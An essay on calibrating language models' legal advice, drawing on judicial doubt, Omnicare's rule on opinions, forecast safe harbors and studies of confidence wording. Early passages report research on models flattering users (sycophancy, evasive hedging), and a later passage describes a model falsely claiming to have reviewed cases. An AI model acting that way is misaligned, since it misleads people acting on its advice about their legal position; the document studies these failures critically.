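Zhang and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But a model that was simply bad at spotting legal issues could get the same scores. A tester could tell the two apart by presenting the same dispute from the employer's side and seeing whether the model's conclusion changed.

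*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) reports much better results. The 12 models it tested on professional dilemmas in four fields recommended actions that matched professional norms 95.9% of the time on average. However, only five of the 107 scenarios concerned honesty in law. The paper also says that lawyers have no equivalent of their duty to the court that requires them to volunteer uncomfortable truths to clients. That understates Rule 2.1, so a high score on those five scenarios would be weak evidence of candour towards a user.

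Sycophancy can also take the form of hedging. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which isn't about law, compared models' independent judgments of people's posts with their replies to the people themselves. When GPT-5's independent judgment went against the person, its reply declined to take a side 17.6% of the time. A model could similarly tell a client with a weak case that the law is unsettled when it is settled against her. Requiring the model to name the authorities on each side would make that harder.

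Users may not notice the slant. Studies reviewed in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that people trusted agreeable models more and rated them less biased.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helps only moderately and can backfire. It worked better to have models consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite. This cut sycophancy to near zero across six models, and the models still responded to real evidence. Before answering the Utah wife, a model could work out what it would tell her husband. If it would assure both of them that they will win, at least one of those answers is wrong.

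A model that always had to produce a contrary source might cite one that doesn't fit. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked models which of several holdings (legal rulings) a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 questions, the correct holding was removed and "none of these" was an option. Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these. They were mostly cheap models on low reasoning settings, so stronger ones may be more careful. The most cautious system in the study, which returns probabilities instead of text, picked a wrong holding in 30%, but it also chose "none" for 26% of the questions that had a correct holding. A disclosure rule for models should therefore accept "I found no serious authority against this" as an answer, and testers should check that answer as strictly as they check a citation.

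## How judges express and suppress doubt

A country's highest court mostly hears questions on which good lawyers, and often lower courts, have disagreed, because when the answer is obvious the losing side has little reason to keep paying for appeals. Yet the court's opinions usually read as if only one answer had been possible. In *Judicial Overstating*, Simon and Scurich (2013) write that American appeal courts usually give many reasons that all support the same result, and present the decision as certain and inevitable. When the US Supreme Court settled the gift-tax question that cost the Williams siblings so much, three of its nine justices thought the law required the opposite result.

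Judicial opinions answer many doubtful questions in a firm tone. It is unclear how much training on them contributes to false confidence in language models, but the firm tone makes judges a risky example for models to copy.

### Ways of recording doubt

Most judicial doubt appears outside the main opinion. A judge who thinks the majority reached the wrong result can write a dissent, and one who agrees with the result but has something to add can write a concurrence. *The Dubitante Opinion* (Czarnezki, 2006) reports that the US Supreme Court produced 203 opinions in its 2004 term, including 61 concurrences and 63 dissents.

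Separate opinions show that the judges disagreed, but not how close any of them found the question. A dissent can sound as certain as the majority opinion. The vote count doesn't help much either, because if all nine justices thought the same reading was 55% likely to be right, they would vote for it unanimously.

A court can also avoid a doubtful question by deciding the case on a narrower ground. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), James Snell had installed an in-ground trampoline, someone sued him over a child's injury, and his insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered landscaping, and the parties argued at length about whether that included installing a trampoline. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not decide that question because Snell had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. Alabama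 law made the application part of the policy, so he lost regardless of what "landscaping" meant.

If Snell had asked a chatbot whether he was covered, a careful answer about the meaning of "landscaping" would have left out the point that decided his case. A model should check whether a doubt affects the result before explaining it at length.

The rarest tool is the dubitante opinion, from the Latin for "doubting", in which a judge doubts a legal point but won't call it wrong. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller described its author as a judge who "cannot quite bring himself to record an open dissent". Czarnezki searched databases going back to the 1600s and found the word in only 626 American cases up to mid-2005. In most of these cases, it expressed a passing doubt. It described a justice's position on the case in only four of the twelve Supreme Court cases.

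Judge Henry Friendly wrote a dubitante opinion in *Feldman v. Allegheny Airlines* (1975), in which a federal appeals court had to apply Connecticut law to an award of damages. Friendly's intuition was that Connecticut's highest court would not uphold the award, but he wrote "I cannot prove it" and went along with the majority "with the gravest doubts". He was forecasting another court's decision, much as an adviser does, but he voted against his forecast. An adviser shouldn't do the same, because a client would want to hear both the intuition and that the adviser couldn't prove it.

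In *Majors v. Abell* (2004), Judge Frank Easterbrook separated his forecast of how the Supreme Court would rule from his view of the correct interpretation. He could not be confident that his colleagues were wrong to expect five justices to agree with them, but he did not understand how their position fitted established constitutional principles.

Dubitante opinions can leave lawyers unsure what the court has decided. If one judge on a panel of three dissents and another is dubitante, lawyers may not know whether the ruling has a majority. Czarnezki thinks the doubting judge's vote counts and the ruling is binding, though it may be a good candidate for reversal. Two people writing about the Florida Supreme Court thought that a judge who marks an opinion only "dubitante" may be neither agreeing nor disagreeing. Czarnezki's view is more practical because it lets the judge express doubt while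 keeping the law settled.

### How clear is clear?

Some legal doctrines make judges say whether a text is clear. The rule of lenity requires them to resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. When a statute is ambiguous, the doctrine of constitutional avoidance allows them to choose a plausible reading that keeps it constitutional. The *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2024, required judges to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

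In *Keynote Address*, a speech he gave as an appeals judge before joining the Supreme Court, Kavanaugh (2017) objected that judges have no shared threshold for calling a statute clear: "Sixty-forty? Eighty-twenty? Who knows." Even if they agreed on eighty-twenty, he added, they would have no way to tell whether a particular statute was 80% clear.

Kavanaugh's examples show that the outcome of a case can depend on whether judges find a statute ambiguous. In the 2012 challenge to President Obama's health-care law, the decision on the requirement to buy insurance depended on whether the statute's word "penalty" was ambiguous enough to be read as a tax. Chief Justice Roberts thought it was, and the four dissenters thought it wasn't. Under *Chevron*, an agency could win even if no judge thought it had the better reading. On a panel of three, one judge might find the statute clear and vote against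 the agency, while the other two thought the agency was probably wrong but deferred to it because they found the statute ambiguous. Kavanaugh wanted judges to stop asking about ambiguity in most cases and adopt the best reading.

Doerfler (2023), in *How Clear is “Clear”?*, replies that a "clear" text is one that is clear enough for present purposes, so the threshold should vary from one doctrine to another. If wrongly adopting a harsh reading of a criminal statute is three times as bad as wrongly adopting a lenient one, a judge should adopt the harsh reading only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is Kavanaugh's best-reading rule. Two judges who assign the same probabilities may still disagree about whether a statute is clear because they disagree about which mistake is worse.

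Kavanaugh also worried that judges could find ambiguity whenever it suited them. Doerfler answers that a judge can just as easily call a somewhat unlikely reading "more likely than not", so the best-reading rule wouldn't remove the temptation. That seems right, but his account explains what the threshold should be better than it shows that judges can tell when a text has reached it. There is no record of how often judges who are 80% sure of a reading turn out to be right.

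Doerfler also distinguishes two kinds of clarity doctrine. An evidence rule controls how a court looks for a statute's meaning. The usual one tells judges to start with the text and consult other sources, such as legislative records, only if the text is unclear. A decision rule, such as lenity, tells judges what to do if they are still unsure after considering all the available evidence. Doerfler thinks ranking sources of evidence usually makes the meaning harder to find, but that a decision rule makes sense if one mistake really is safer than the other.

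Both kinds have counterparts in a model's behaviour. A model that searches for more material only when its first answer seems doubtful follows an evidence rule, and if it is overconfident it will stop too early. Meta AI rated its answer on the Indian contract amendment 10 out of 10, so that rule would not have led it to the recalled judgment.

A decision rule would be more useful. When doubt remains after a proper search, a model can recommend the option that is safe under either reading of the law. If a user may have two or three years to sue, depending on how a court reads a statute, the model can say that the deadline is unsettled and firmly advise suing within two years.

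### Why opinions sound certain

Simon and Scurich consider two explanations for overstated opinions. The first is the coherence effect. As people work through a hard decision, their view of the arguments shifts to fit the conclusion they are moving towards.

Simon et al. (2004) describe a 1999 experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which college students gave a verdict in a complex legal case. As the students approached a decision, they rated the inferences supporting it as stronger and the opposing ones as weaker. In *A Third View of the Black Box*, Simon (2004) explains that the premises shape the conclusion, and the emerging conclusion also changes how people see the premises.

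A Utah judge might at first rate the pension ruling's support for the wife at six out of ten and the basketball ruling's support for her husband at five. By the time the judge decides for the wife, those ratings may have drifted to nine and two, although the judge has heard no new arguments. The judge could then sincerely call the case easy in an opinion, and asking for a confidence level at that stage would not recover the original doubt. Real judges also underestimate how often higher courts will reverse them. Still, the experiment used students and measured their ratings of arguments, so it can't show how much of the certainty in published opinions comes from this effect.

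The second explanation is that judges overstate on purpose because they think the public will respect a court that sounds certain. Simon and Scurich (2011) tested whether this works in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making* by giving 700 people three judicial decisions, each with one of four types of reasoning. The participants rated how acceptable the decisions were and how legitimate the decision-maker was, regardless of the outcome. Overstated, one-sided reasons did not improve their ratings, which were more favourable when the judges admitted that both sides had a good case.

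People may find it hard to ignore the outcome, though, and later researchers cite this study as evidence that people judge a court's legitimacy mainly by whether they agree with the result. The participants were also reading about other people's disputes. Someone going through her own divorce might react differently to an answer that gives her husband's side some credit.

Simon and Scurich conclude that overstatement is better explained by how judges think than by an intent to persuade. Their experiment does not establish this, because judges might overstate deliberately even if it fails to persuade the public. They may wrongly believe that it works, or they may be writing mainly for lawyers and other judges.

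The coherence effect would be fairly easy to look for in a language model. A tester could ask the model to rate each argument separately, before being given the question it had to answer, and again after writing a conclusion. If the ratings moved apart without new evidence, the earlier ones would probably be a better basis for the model's stated confidence.

Strong wording can also be a sign of a losing argument. Long and Christensen counted intensifiers, such as "clearly", "obviously" and "undoubtedly", in 526 Supreme Court opinions from 2006 to 2009. *Supreme Court justices subconsciously attack when they lose*, from BYU News, reports that the justices used significantly more of them when writing for the losing side. Justice Kennedy's rate nearly tripled in dissent, while Justice Ginsburg's barely rose. Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Scalia had the highest rates overall, although both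 had criticised lawyers for the same habit. Roberts complained that lawyers on both sides of every case write that their client "clearly deserves to win".

Christensen thinks dissenting justices write this way because they feel threatened, but a word count can't establish that. Another possible explanation is that a justice writing for the majority needs other justices to sign the opinion, and they may insist on milder language, while a lone dissenter can write freely. Under either explanation, readers learn little from "clearly" about how strong the argument is. A developer could make a model sound less sure by deleting the word from its answers, but that alone wouldn't improve calibration, which would require the model to use the word less often when it is wrong than when it is right.

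### What firm language does for other courts

Legal writing guides tell judges to sound sure. *The (Dis)Advantage of Certainty* (Corley and Wedeking, 2014) quotes one handbook that advises them to "be definite". Corley and Wedeking tested whether this makes lower courts more likely to follow a ruling. For 110 Supreme Court opinions from the 1976 to 1986 terms, they measured the share of words that came from a list of 83 "certainty" words and stems, including "always", "never", "must" and "clearly". They compared this with how federal appeals courts interpreted the opinions in 2,772 later decisions, using a commercial citation service's classification of each interpretation as positive, neutral or negative.

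With other factors held constant, the predicted chance of positive treatment rose from 57% for the opinion with the least certain language to 72% for the opinion with the most certain. About one extra certainty word per page was associated with a rise of three percentage points, somewhat less than the five points for a unanimous decision.

Part of this may not be an effect of tone. "Must" is on the list, so a sentence such as "the police must obtain a warrant" counts as certain, even though it states a duty rather than how sure the Court was. The list also includes "commit", which is hard to avoid when writing about criminal law. The Court may also use firmer language when its legal argument is stronger, and a stronger argument would itself give lower courts a better reason to follow the decision. Corley and Wedeking controlled for case complexity, unanimity and several other factors, but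 they had no direct measure of the argument's strength.

*A bottom-up approach to lower court influence on the Supreme Court*, by Bowie, Masood and colleagues, studied influence in the other direction, from lower courts to higher ones. It compared 510 UK Supreme Court decisions with the Court of Appeal judgments under review and measured how much wording the justices had borrowed. They borrowed more from analytical judgments and less from emotional ones. The estimated effect of certainty was positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The two studies don't really conflict, because lower courts have to follow their superiors and want to know what the rule is, while a supreme court is free to ignore the wording of the court below. The British study also measured certainty with a newer word list, whose makers say that words like "really" and "of course" can reflect bravado.

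Corley and Wedeking acknowledge that their own advice carries a danger. They cite an experiment in which jurors found a confident witness more credible whether or not the testimony was consistent. They also warn that if justices always sound highly certain, their certainty will lose its value as a signal. Language models already have this problem, since a user who always gets the same firm tone can't learn anything from the tone.

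### A ruling and a prediction

Judges have two good reasons to be firm. The parties need their dispute to end, and lower courts, lawyers and the public need a rule they can apply. For example, a trial judge would struggle to apply a holding that unvested stock options are 60% likely to be marital property.

These reasons justify a firm order and a clear rule, but they don't require the judge to exaggerate the strength of the argument. The Utah Supreme Court could write that the question was close and still hold that unvested options are marital property, and trial judges would know what to do. But if Corley and Wedeking are right about the effect of tone, some lower courts might look harder for ways around the ruling.

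A language model has no such authority to protect. A ruling from Utah's highest court would become Utah law, as *Davidson* became Nebraska's, even if the reasoning was poor. In 1953 Justice Robert Jackson wrote of the US Supreme Court that "we are infallible only because we are final". A chatbot could give the wife the same conclusion in the same words, and the judge in her case could still reject it. Its answer can only report the law or predict a ruling, so it is wrong if the law is different or the judge rules differently. If real doubts in the answer make her less willing to rely on it, that is a good result.

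Clear guidance still matters to her, but it can be about what she should do. The advice "Don't sign until a Utah divorce lawyer has looked at the options" can be completely firm even though the law behind it is unsettled.

A model that reports settled law resembles a lower-court judge who applies a precedent. In *Snell*, Judge Kevin Newsom joined the decision but thought Alabama's highest court had misread the state's insurance statute by holding that every application is part of the policy. He accepted that his court was "stuck with that interpretation, even if erroneous". Because his criticism didn't unsettle the law, a model should tell an Alabama policyholder firmly that the application is part of the policy, and perhaps add that a federal judge disagrees with the rule.

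### Asking language models what words mean

Newsom's separate opinion in *Snell* is better known for its candid account of how he had tried to work out whether Snell's trampoline was landscaping, before the court found that it didn't need to decide. Dictionaries gave him no single test. Photographs of the trampoline made him doubt that it was landscaping, but he couldn't say why. He had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word, and the answer covered both practical and decorative changes to land. Asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard replied that it depended on the definition and that "There is no right or wrong answer."

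Newsom took both models' answers to mean that the work might be landscaping, and he thought the precise details unimportant. But the difference between the answers could change a judge's ruling, because courts usually read an ambiguous insurance policy in the policyholder's favour, which is a decision rule in Doerfler's sense. A judge who accepted a firm "no" from one model would rule for the insurer, while a judge who accepted "it depends" from another might rule for Snell.

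Newsom recognized that a single answer hides how sure a model is. He suggested asking for a confidence level, or asking the same question many times and counting the answers. He tried something similar a few months later in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), where the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a victim, which would lengthen the robber's sentence. Under the court's precedents, threatening someone with a gun was enough. Newsom agreed that he had to follow those precedents, although he thought they were wrong.

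He asked Claude twice for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained" and got two slightly different answers. This worried him, so he asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the same question ten times each, starting a new chat every time. He reasoned that wildly different answers would suggest a lack of confidence and consistent ones would justify more trust. All thirty answers shared a core meaning, which he read as requiring force applied through direct contact or some object.

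He also came to see the small variations as a point in the models' favour. As the National Law Review summarises his argument, a survey of every living speaker of American English would also produce answers that shared a core and differed at the margins. AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings* quotes him calling the models' answers "a little (but just a little) fuzzy around the edges".

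A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if the same question gets different answers over time, the answers are opinions rather than empirical facts. It also objects that the companies don't disclose their training data and that small, unrepresentative groups help fine-tune the models.

The first objection is too strong, because survey answers also vary and surveys are still empirical. But Newsom's comparison has a weakness too, since ten answers from one model don't represent ten speakers. The amount of variation depends partly on a setting called temperature, which Newsom discusses. A developer can turn it down until the answers are nearly identical, even if the public disagrees about what the words mean.

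Asking a model the same question thirty times also won't reveal a meaning that every answer leaves out. In a footnote in *Snell*, Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", and it described only a sled, but in the American South the word can also mean a knitted hat.

The models' answers in *Deleon* may have been consistent without settling the disputed point. ChatGPT's first definition mentioned limiting someone's movement by "physical force or some kind of device". Newsom could take that as support for requiring physical contact or a barrier, but a prosecutor could reply that a gun is a device. Newsom deliberately asked only for the general meaning because he thought models were better at describing usage than at applying it to a case. That choice was reasonable, but it makes thirty similar definitions weak evidence about whether pointing a gun counts.

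Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, concludes that practical problems make widespread use of models for this purpose undesirable for now, but expects judges to use them more and so recommends ways to do it better. Lawyers are still discussing the idea, and an article in Colorado Lawyer (2026) on using models to interpret insurance contracts returned to both of Newsom's opinions. Newsom proposed only that judges consider models alongside dictionaries and other tools, and he published his questions and the models' answers so that readers could check them.

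Even a perfect account of ordinary meaning would be the wrong answer for many chatbot users. A defendant in Florida who asks whether pointing a gun counts as physical restraint needs to know that it does under Eleventh Circuit precedent. A good answer would add that federal appeals courts are split and that two judges in *Deleon* want their court to reconsider. A model that gave the ordinary meaning every time would look very confident by Newsom's test but would mislead the defendant about their sentence.

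## General disclaimers, specific caveats and the basis of an opinion

If a chatbot tells the Utah wife that her husband's options are marital property, she will probably assume that the answer is based on Utah law. If it isn't, a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes won't correct that assumption. American judges have faced both problems in lawsuits by investors, who often have to rely on a company's opinions without seeing the basis for them.

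### What "we believe" implies

Omnicare, the largest American provider of pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, offered shares to the public in 2005. It wrote in its registration statement, which companies must file before such a sale, that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers and others complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under a statute that makes companies liable for misleading registration statements even if they did not intend to deceive investors.

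In *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The funds suing Omnicare had argued that "we believe we are following the law" means the same as "we are following the law", so it was false if Omnicare had broken the law. Justice Kagan rejected this, writing that someone who says "I think the coffee is hot" doesn't express the certainty of someone who says "the coffee is hot".

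Kagan also rejected Omnicare's argument that a sincere opinion could never mislead, whatever the company left out, because a reader may reasonably draw conclusions about how the speaker formed the opinion. An investor who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" expects some meaningful legal inquiry behind it. A company that believes this sentence could still mislead investors with it if the company never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers had advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government took the opposite view.

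This doesn't oblige a company to list every doubt. In Kagan's example, six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer has reservations. The company can leave out the junior's view, even if the junior proves to be right, because readers don't expect every known fact to support an opinion. But if the junior had found a serious argument that someone was likely to raise, the English rule in *Barker* could require the lawyers to warn a client about it. The duty to warn depends on what a client needs to know before deciding, rather than on what a statement leads readers to assume, which was the issue in *Omnicare*.

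Kagan said a company could avoid liability if it would "divulge an opinion's basis, or else make clear the real tentativeness" of its belief. Justice Scalia thought this required too much. He argued that someone who relies on an expert also relies on the expert's judgment about how much research is enough, so an opinion implies only that the speaker considers its basis sufficient. He also said that "in my estimation" already expresses doubt, and asked whether a company would now have to write "In my highly tentative estimation?"

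His joke is fair, because a stronger hedge doesn't show what the speaker checked. His main argument works less well for language models. Lawyers learn in training how much research is enough, and a client can sue for malpractice if they do too little. A model can give an opinion on Utah property law without looking anything up, in the same words it would use after an hour's research. Kagan quoted an 1884 English judgment on a similar imbalance. When one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion.

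A model can meet this standard with a sentence such as "I searched Utah's published appeals decisions" or "I haven't looked for recent cases," provided the sentence is true. Kagan noted that a chief executive who says "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution because we use a patented technology" makes a false statement if the company has no such technology, even if the belief is sincere. A model also makes a false statement if it writes "based on my review of Utah cases" without having reviewed any.

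The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. It told them to consider an allegation that one of the company's lawyers had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk". They also had to consider Omnicare's own caveats that several states were taking action against manufacturers over similar payments, and that the law might later be interpreted differently from how the company read it.

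### Why boilerplate doesn't protect a forecast

Omnicare's statement was about its present conduct. Congress had given companies stronger protection for forecasts in 1995. Supporters of the law in the Senate said it would let companies discuss their future without the threat of a lawsuit (Congressional Record, 1995). In the House the next day, a supporter said companies were afraid to publish forecasts because they could be sued if they failed "to predict the future with total accuracy" (Congressional Record, 1995).

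Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, investors generally can't win damages over a failed forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results materially different. The company can also avoid liability if investors don't prove it knew the forecast was false or misleading. The protection doesn't cover some forecasts, including those a company makes when it first sells shares to the public.

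The first route protects a company whose forecast turns out to be wrong, as long as it told investors what might make it wrong. A warning that applies equally to every forecast isn't enough, because it gives investors no reason to trust one forecast less than another. Kramer Levin's *Second Circuit Holds That PSLRA’s Safe Harbor Provisions Shield American Express*, a law firm's account of a leading appeal, explains that the warning must give substantive information about factors that could realistically change the result.

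That appeal, *Slayton v. American Express* (2010), shows that a warning can cover the right risk and still be inadequate. American Express had made a forecast about its high-yield investments, which pay more interest because they are riskier. Latham & Watkins' *Second Circuit Wades Into the PSLRA* quotes the company's warning about "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" and further losses. The judges found this too vague. Dykema's *New Guidance for Protecting Forward-Looking Statements* reports that the company used the same cautionary information in January and May 2001. By May the deterioration was no longer only "potential", because that month's report also disclosed a $182 million loss.

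A model could make the same mistake with the Indian contract-law question in Case 51. If it stated the Supreme Court of India's 2022 ruling and warned that the court might reconsider it, the caveat would be about the right case but out of date, because the court had already recalled the judgment.

In 2015 the D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, revived a fraud suit against Harman International Industries, a maker of audio equipment and car electronics. Simpson Thacher's *D.C. Circuit* (2015) explains that the warnings accompanying a forecast had to be specific to the company and tailored to that forecast. Pillsbury's *Court of Appeals Warns Against Complacency in PSLRA Safe Harbor* (2015) adds that a warning can't be meaningful if it ignores what has already happened.

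The statute has nevertheless produced a great deal of boilerplate. Oil & Gas Journal's *All that boilerplate* blames it for the "windy" text that companies have put on press releases and slides since 1995. One likely reason is that empty warnings don't count under the law but aren't penalised either, and they take almost no effort to add. A company that gives a vague warning may still win its case. American Express did, because the investors hadn't alleged enough to show that it knew its forecast was false.

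A developer who rewarded a model for every caveat would probably get a similar result. To avoid this, the developer would have to penalize caveats that would fit any other answer equally well.

### Experts in court

Expert witnesses give opinions on subjects their listeners usually can't assess for themselves. In English civil cases, the expert's duty to help the court overrides any duty to the side paying them. Under Practice Direction 35, an expert who can't give an opinion without qualification must state the qualification in the report. Where experts hold a range of views, the report must summarise the range and give reasons for the expert's own view.

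Suppose a surveyor values a house at £400,000 without being able to get into the loft. If the surveyor writes "I couldn't inspect the roof timbers, and replacing them would cost about £30,000", the judge can see what the valuation depends on and order another inspection. "All valuations are uncertain" would also be true, but it wouldn't help the judge do either.

American experts have often testified "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", largely because lawyers and judges expected it. Scientists have no agreed meaning for the phrase, so one juror might take it to mean 99% certain and another anything above 50%. In 2016 the National Commission on Forensic Science, which advised the US Justice Department, recommended abandoning it. The Attorney General, Loretta Lynch, then told the department's laboratories and prosecutors to stop using the phrase unless a judge or the law required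 it.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which governs whether a judge admits expert testimony, changed in December 2023. The side calling the expert must now show that the opinion more likely than not "reflects a reliable application" of reliable methods to the facts. The old wording required the expert to have applied the methods reliably. Under the new wording, the judge must examine the opinion itself, since an expert can use a sound method and then claim more than it supports.

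The committee that drafted the amendment was particularly concerned with forensic experts. Its note says they should avoid claiming absolute certainty, or reasonable scientific certainty, if their method is subjective and so open to error. It also says judges should, where possible, get an estimate of the method's error rate. Suppose a firearms examiner compares the marks on a bullet with those made by a suspect's gun, and examiners get 2% of such comparisons wrong. The examiner may feel certain of a match, but a method with that error rate doesn't justify a claim of certainty.

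Developers can collect far more evidence of this kind than most experts can. If only 85% of the property-law answers a model called certain were right, it shouldn't call the next one certain. It is harder to find past questions that are similar enough to the new one. A good record on settled Indiana law is weak evidence that the model will be right about an open question in Utah.

### What readers assume

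The Supreme Court decided what a reasonable investor would assume without any experiment on investors. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) reports nine studies with 2,784 people that compared what readers take from plain everyday statements with what they take from statements the speaker called certain.

In one scenario, a noise wakes a couple at night and the man asks the time. When the woman answered "It is three o'clock", 70% of participants thought she had checked. That fell to 38% for "It is certainly three o'clock" and 28% for "I am certain it is three o'clock". The researchers then asked 25 students to play the woman's part. Twenty would have used the plain sentence if they had a watch to look at, and 19 would have said "I am certain" if they didn't.

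Plain statements therefore seem to carry much the same implication that Kagan found in "we believe", although the studies didn't test that phrase. Deleting words like "certainly" and "clearly" may not fix overconfident models, because the sentence that remains may lead more readers to assume that the model has looked the answer up.

Participants were also more willing to accept plain statements without asking for evidence. They leaned towards accepting statements like "Jack owns two cars" in 65% of ratings, compared with 43% for versions that claimed certainty, like "Jack surely owns two cars".

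Experts' forecasts were a partial exception. In one study, 70% of participants thought a political scientist who said "it is certain" that a candidate would win was more likely to be right than a colleague who simply predicted a win. When a later study changed the wording to "I am certain", the figure fell to 42%. A chatbot's legal forecast may be more like these predictions than like a statement of the time, so an impersonal "it is certain that the court will divide the options" could add to false confidence.

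"Certain" can also change how people read a number. Participants read about a plan to save some of 600 people stranded in a war zone. Among those who chose a plan that would save 200, 9% took this to mean 200 or more. When the description said it was certain that 200 would be saved, 39% took it that way. A client who hears that she is "certain to get $50,000" might likewise treat that figure as a minimum.

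Expressions of doubt protected the speaker. In another study, two men each estimated a distance at 50 miles, and both were off by ten miles. The one who said he wasn't certain got an average of 5.3 out of 7 for correctness, compared with 2.3 for the one who stated his figure plainly. If users or paid raters judge chatbots in the same way, a model could get more credit by hedging everything.

Teigen and Juanchich used short invented scenarios with human speakers and nothing at stake, so their results may not carry over fully to chatbots. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search tool. When the tool expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically reliable.

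In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often models' ordinary explanations were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect each model's internal confidence, people became better at telling which answers to trust. This is better evidence for hedging only when a model is unsure than for hedging more overall.

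Both experiments used models that are now old, and the right wording helps only if the model uses it in the right places. On a set of hard factual questions, Tao and colleagues found an average gap of 48 percentage points between how confident GPT-5-mini sounded and how often it was right. Telling the model to hedge when it was uncertain reduced the gap only to 34 points.

The human ratings behind this measure also leave out some disagreement. Of 50,000 ratings, the researchers kept only the 12,762 that fell close to the average for the intended level of confidence. They wanted to remove mistakes by tired or careless raters, but some of the ratings they removed may reflect real differences in how people understood the phrases.

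### Four answers to one question

Suppose the Utah wife asks a chatbot whether she is entitled to a share of her husband's unvested options, and adds that he wants her to sign a settlement that leaves them out. The shortest answer is a flat assertion:

> Yes. Stock options granted during a marriage are marital property in Utah, even if they haven't vested. You shouldn't sign a settlement that leaves them out.

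The first two sentences present an open question as settled. In *Williams v. Ely*, the Massachusetts court accepted that the lawyers' view was reasonable but faulted them for making it sound certain, and this answer has the same defect. She doesn't learn that her husband has a respectable argument, so she can't weigh the risk of refusing his offer. Given the results above, she will probably also assume the chatbot has checked. Even if a judge later gives her half the options, as predicted, the answer will still have been bad advice.

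Many chatbots would add a general disclaimer:

> Yes. Stock options granted during a marriage are marital property in Utah, even if they haven't vested. You shouldn't sign a settlement that leaves them out. I can make mistakes, and this is not legal advice. Please consult a qualified lawyer.

The last sentence is good advice. But the chatbot could have put the same disclaimer under a correct answer about Indiana, so it gives her no reason to doubt this answer more than that one. It resembles the general health warning in *Barker*, and it would fail the test for forecasts because it names no factor that could change the result. This does not settle whether it would protect the chatbot's developer in court.

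The model could instead hedge every sentence:

> It's possible that Utah courts may divide property earned during a marriage. Unvested stock options might be included, though this could depend on various factors. Some judges might perhaps see it differently. You may want to consider whether signing is right for you.

This answer makes its tentativeness clear, as Kagan suggested, but much of what it hedges isn't in doubt. Utah courts, for example, do divide property earned during a marriage. The third sentence suggests that adverse authority exists but cites none, and the last avoids giving advice. A lawyer who wrote this would protect himself but not tell his client which point was in dispute.

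Hedging every claim can make an answer less calibrated than hedging none, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an answer makes four claims, three settled and 98% likely to be right, and one open and 60% likely. If every claim carries a "might" that the reader takes to mean 60%, the average penalty for miscalibration under the Brier score is 3 × (0.98 − 0.60)² ÷ 4, or about 0.11. If every claim sounds 98% certain, only the open one is miscalibrated, and the penalty is about 0.04.

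By this measure, hedging everything is three times worse than the flat answer. But the flat answer is still unsafe, because its one miscalibrated claim is the one she is about to act on. The measure averages over claims, so misjudging a detail counts as much as misjudging a settlement.

A better answer is firm about the settled law and puts the doubt where it belongs:

> Utah courts divide property earned during a marriage, and since 1982 that has included pension rights a spouse can't collect yet. No Utah appeals court has decided whether unvested stock options count. I think there's about a 60% chance that a trial judge would count your husband's, at least in part, because they resemble a pension. The strongest case against you is a 1992 Utah ruling that let a basketball player keep the pay he would earn by playing after his divorce, and Indiana's courts reject claims like yours. If the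 judge follows that approach, you could get nothing from the options. I suggest not signing until you've found out why and when his employer granted them and asked a Utah divorce lawyer about the 1992 ruling. I searched Utah's published appeals decisions, but not trial rulings.

This answer tells her that the point is unsettled, which the Nebraska court said Beverly Wood's lawyer had to disclose. It also says what she could lose. The 60% is clearly a forecast of what a trial judge would do, and the answer names the authority against her, including Indiana's, as an adviser should. The last sentence gives the basis for the opinion, which was the concern in *Omnicare*. The answer leaves out *Merrill*, which set no rule and would add little to the advice.

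An answer in this format can still be wrong. The 60%, for example, could be badly calibrated. Detail also makes an answer more persuasive. Kagan observed that "I believe we have 1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" suggests a closer investigation than "I believe we have enough supply on hand." If the model had invented the 1992 ruling, the fourth answer would mislead the wife more than the vague third one.

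### Do caveats tire readers?

The fourth answer has almost 140 words, and the first has fewer than 30. People who see a warning every time may stop reading warnings. This is a strong objection to general disclaimers and to hedging every sentence, but a weaker one to specific caveats, because a model should include those only when it has a serious doubt to report.

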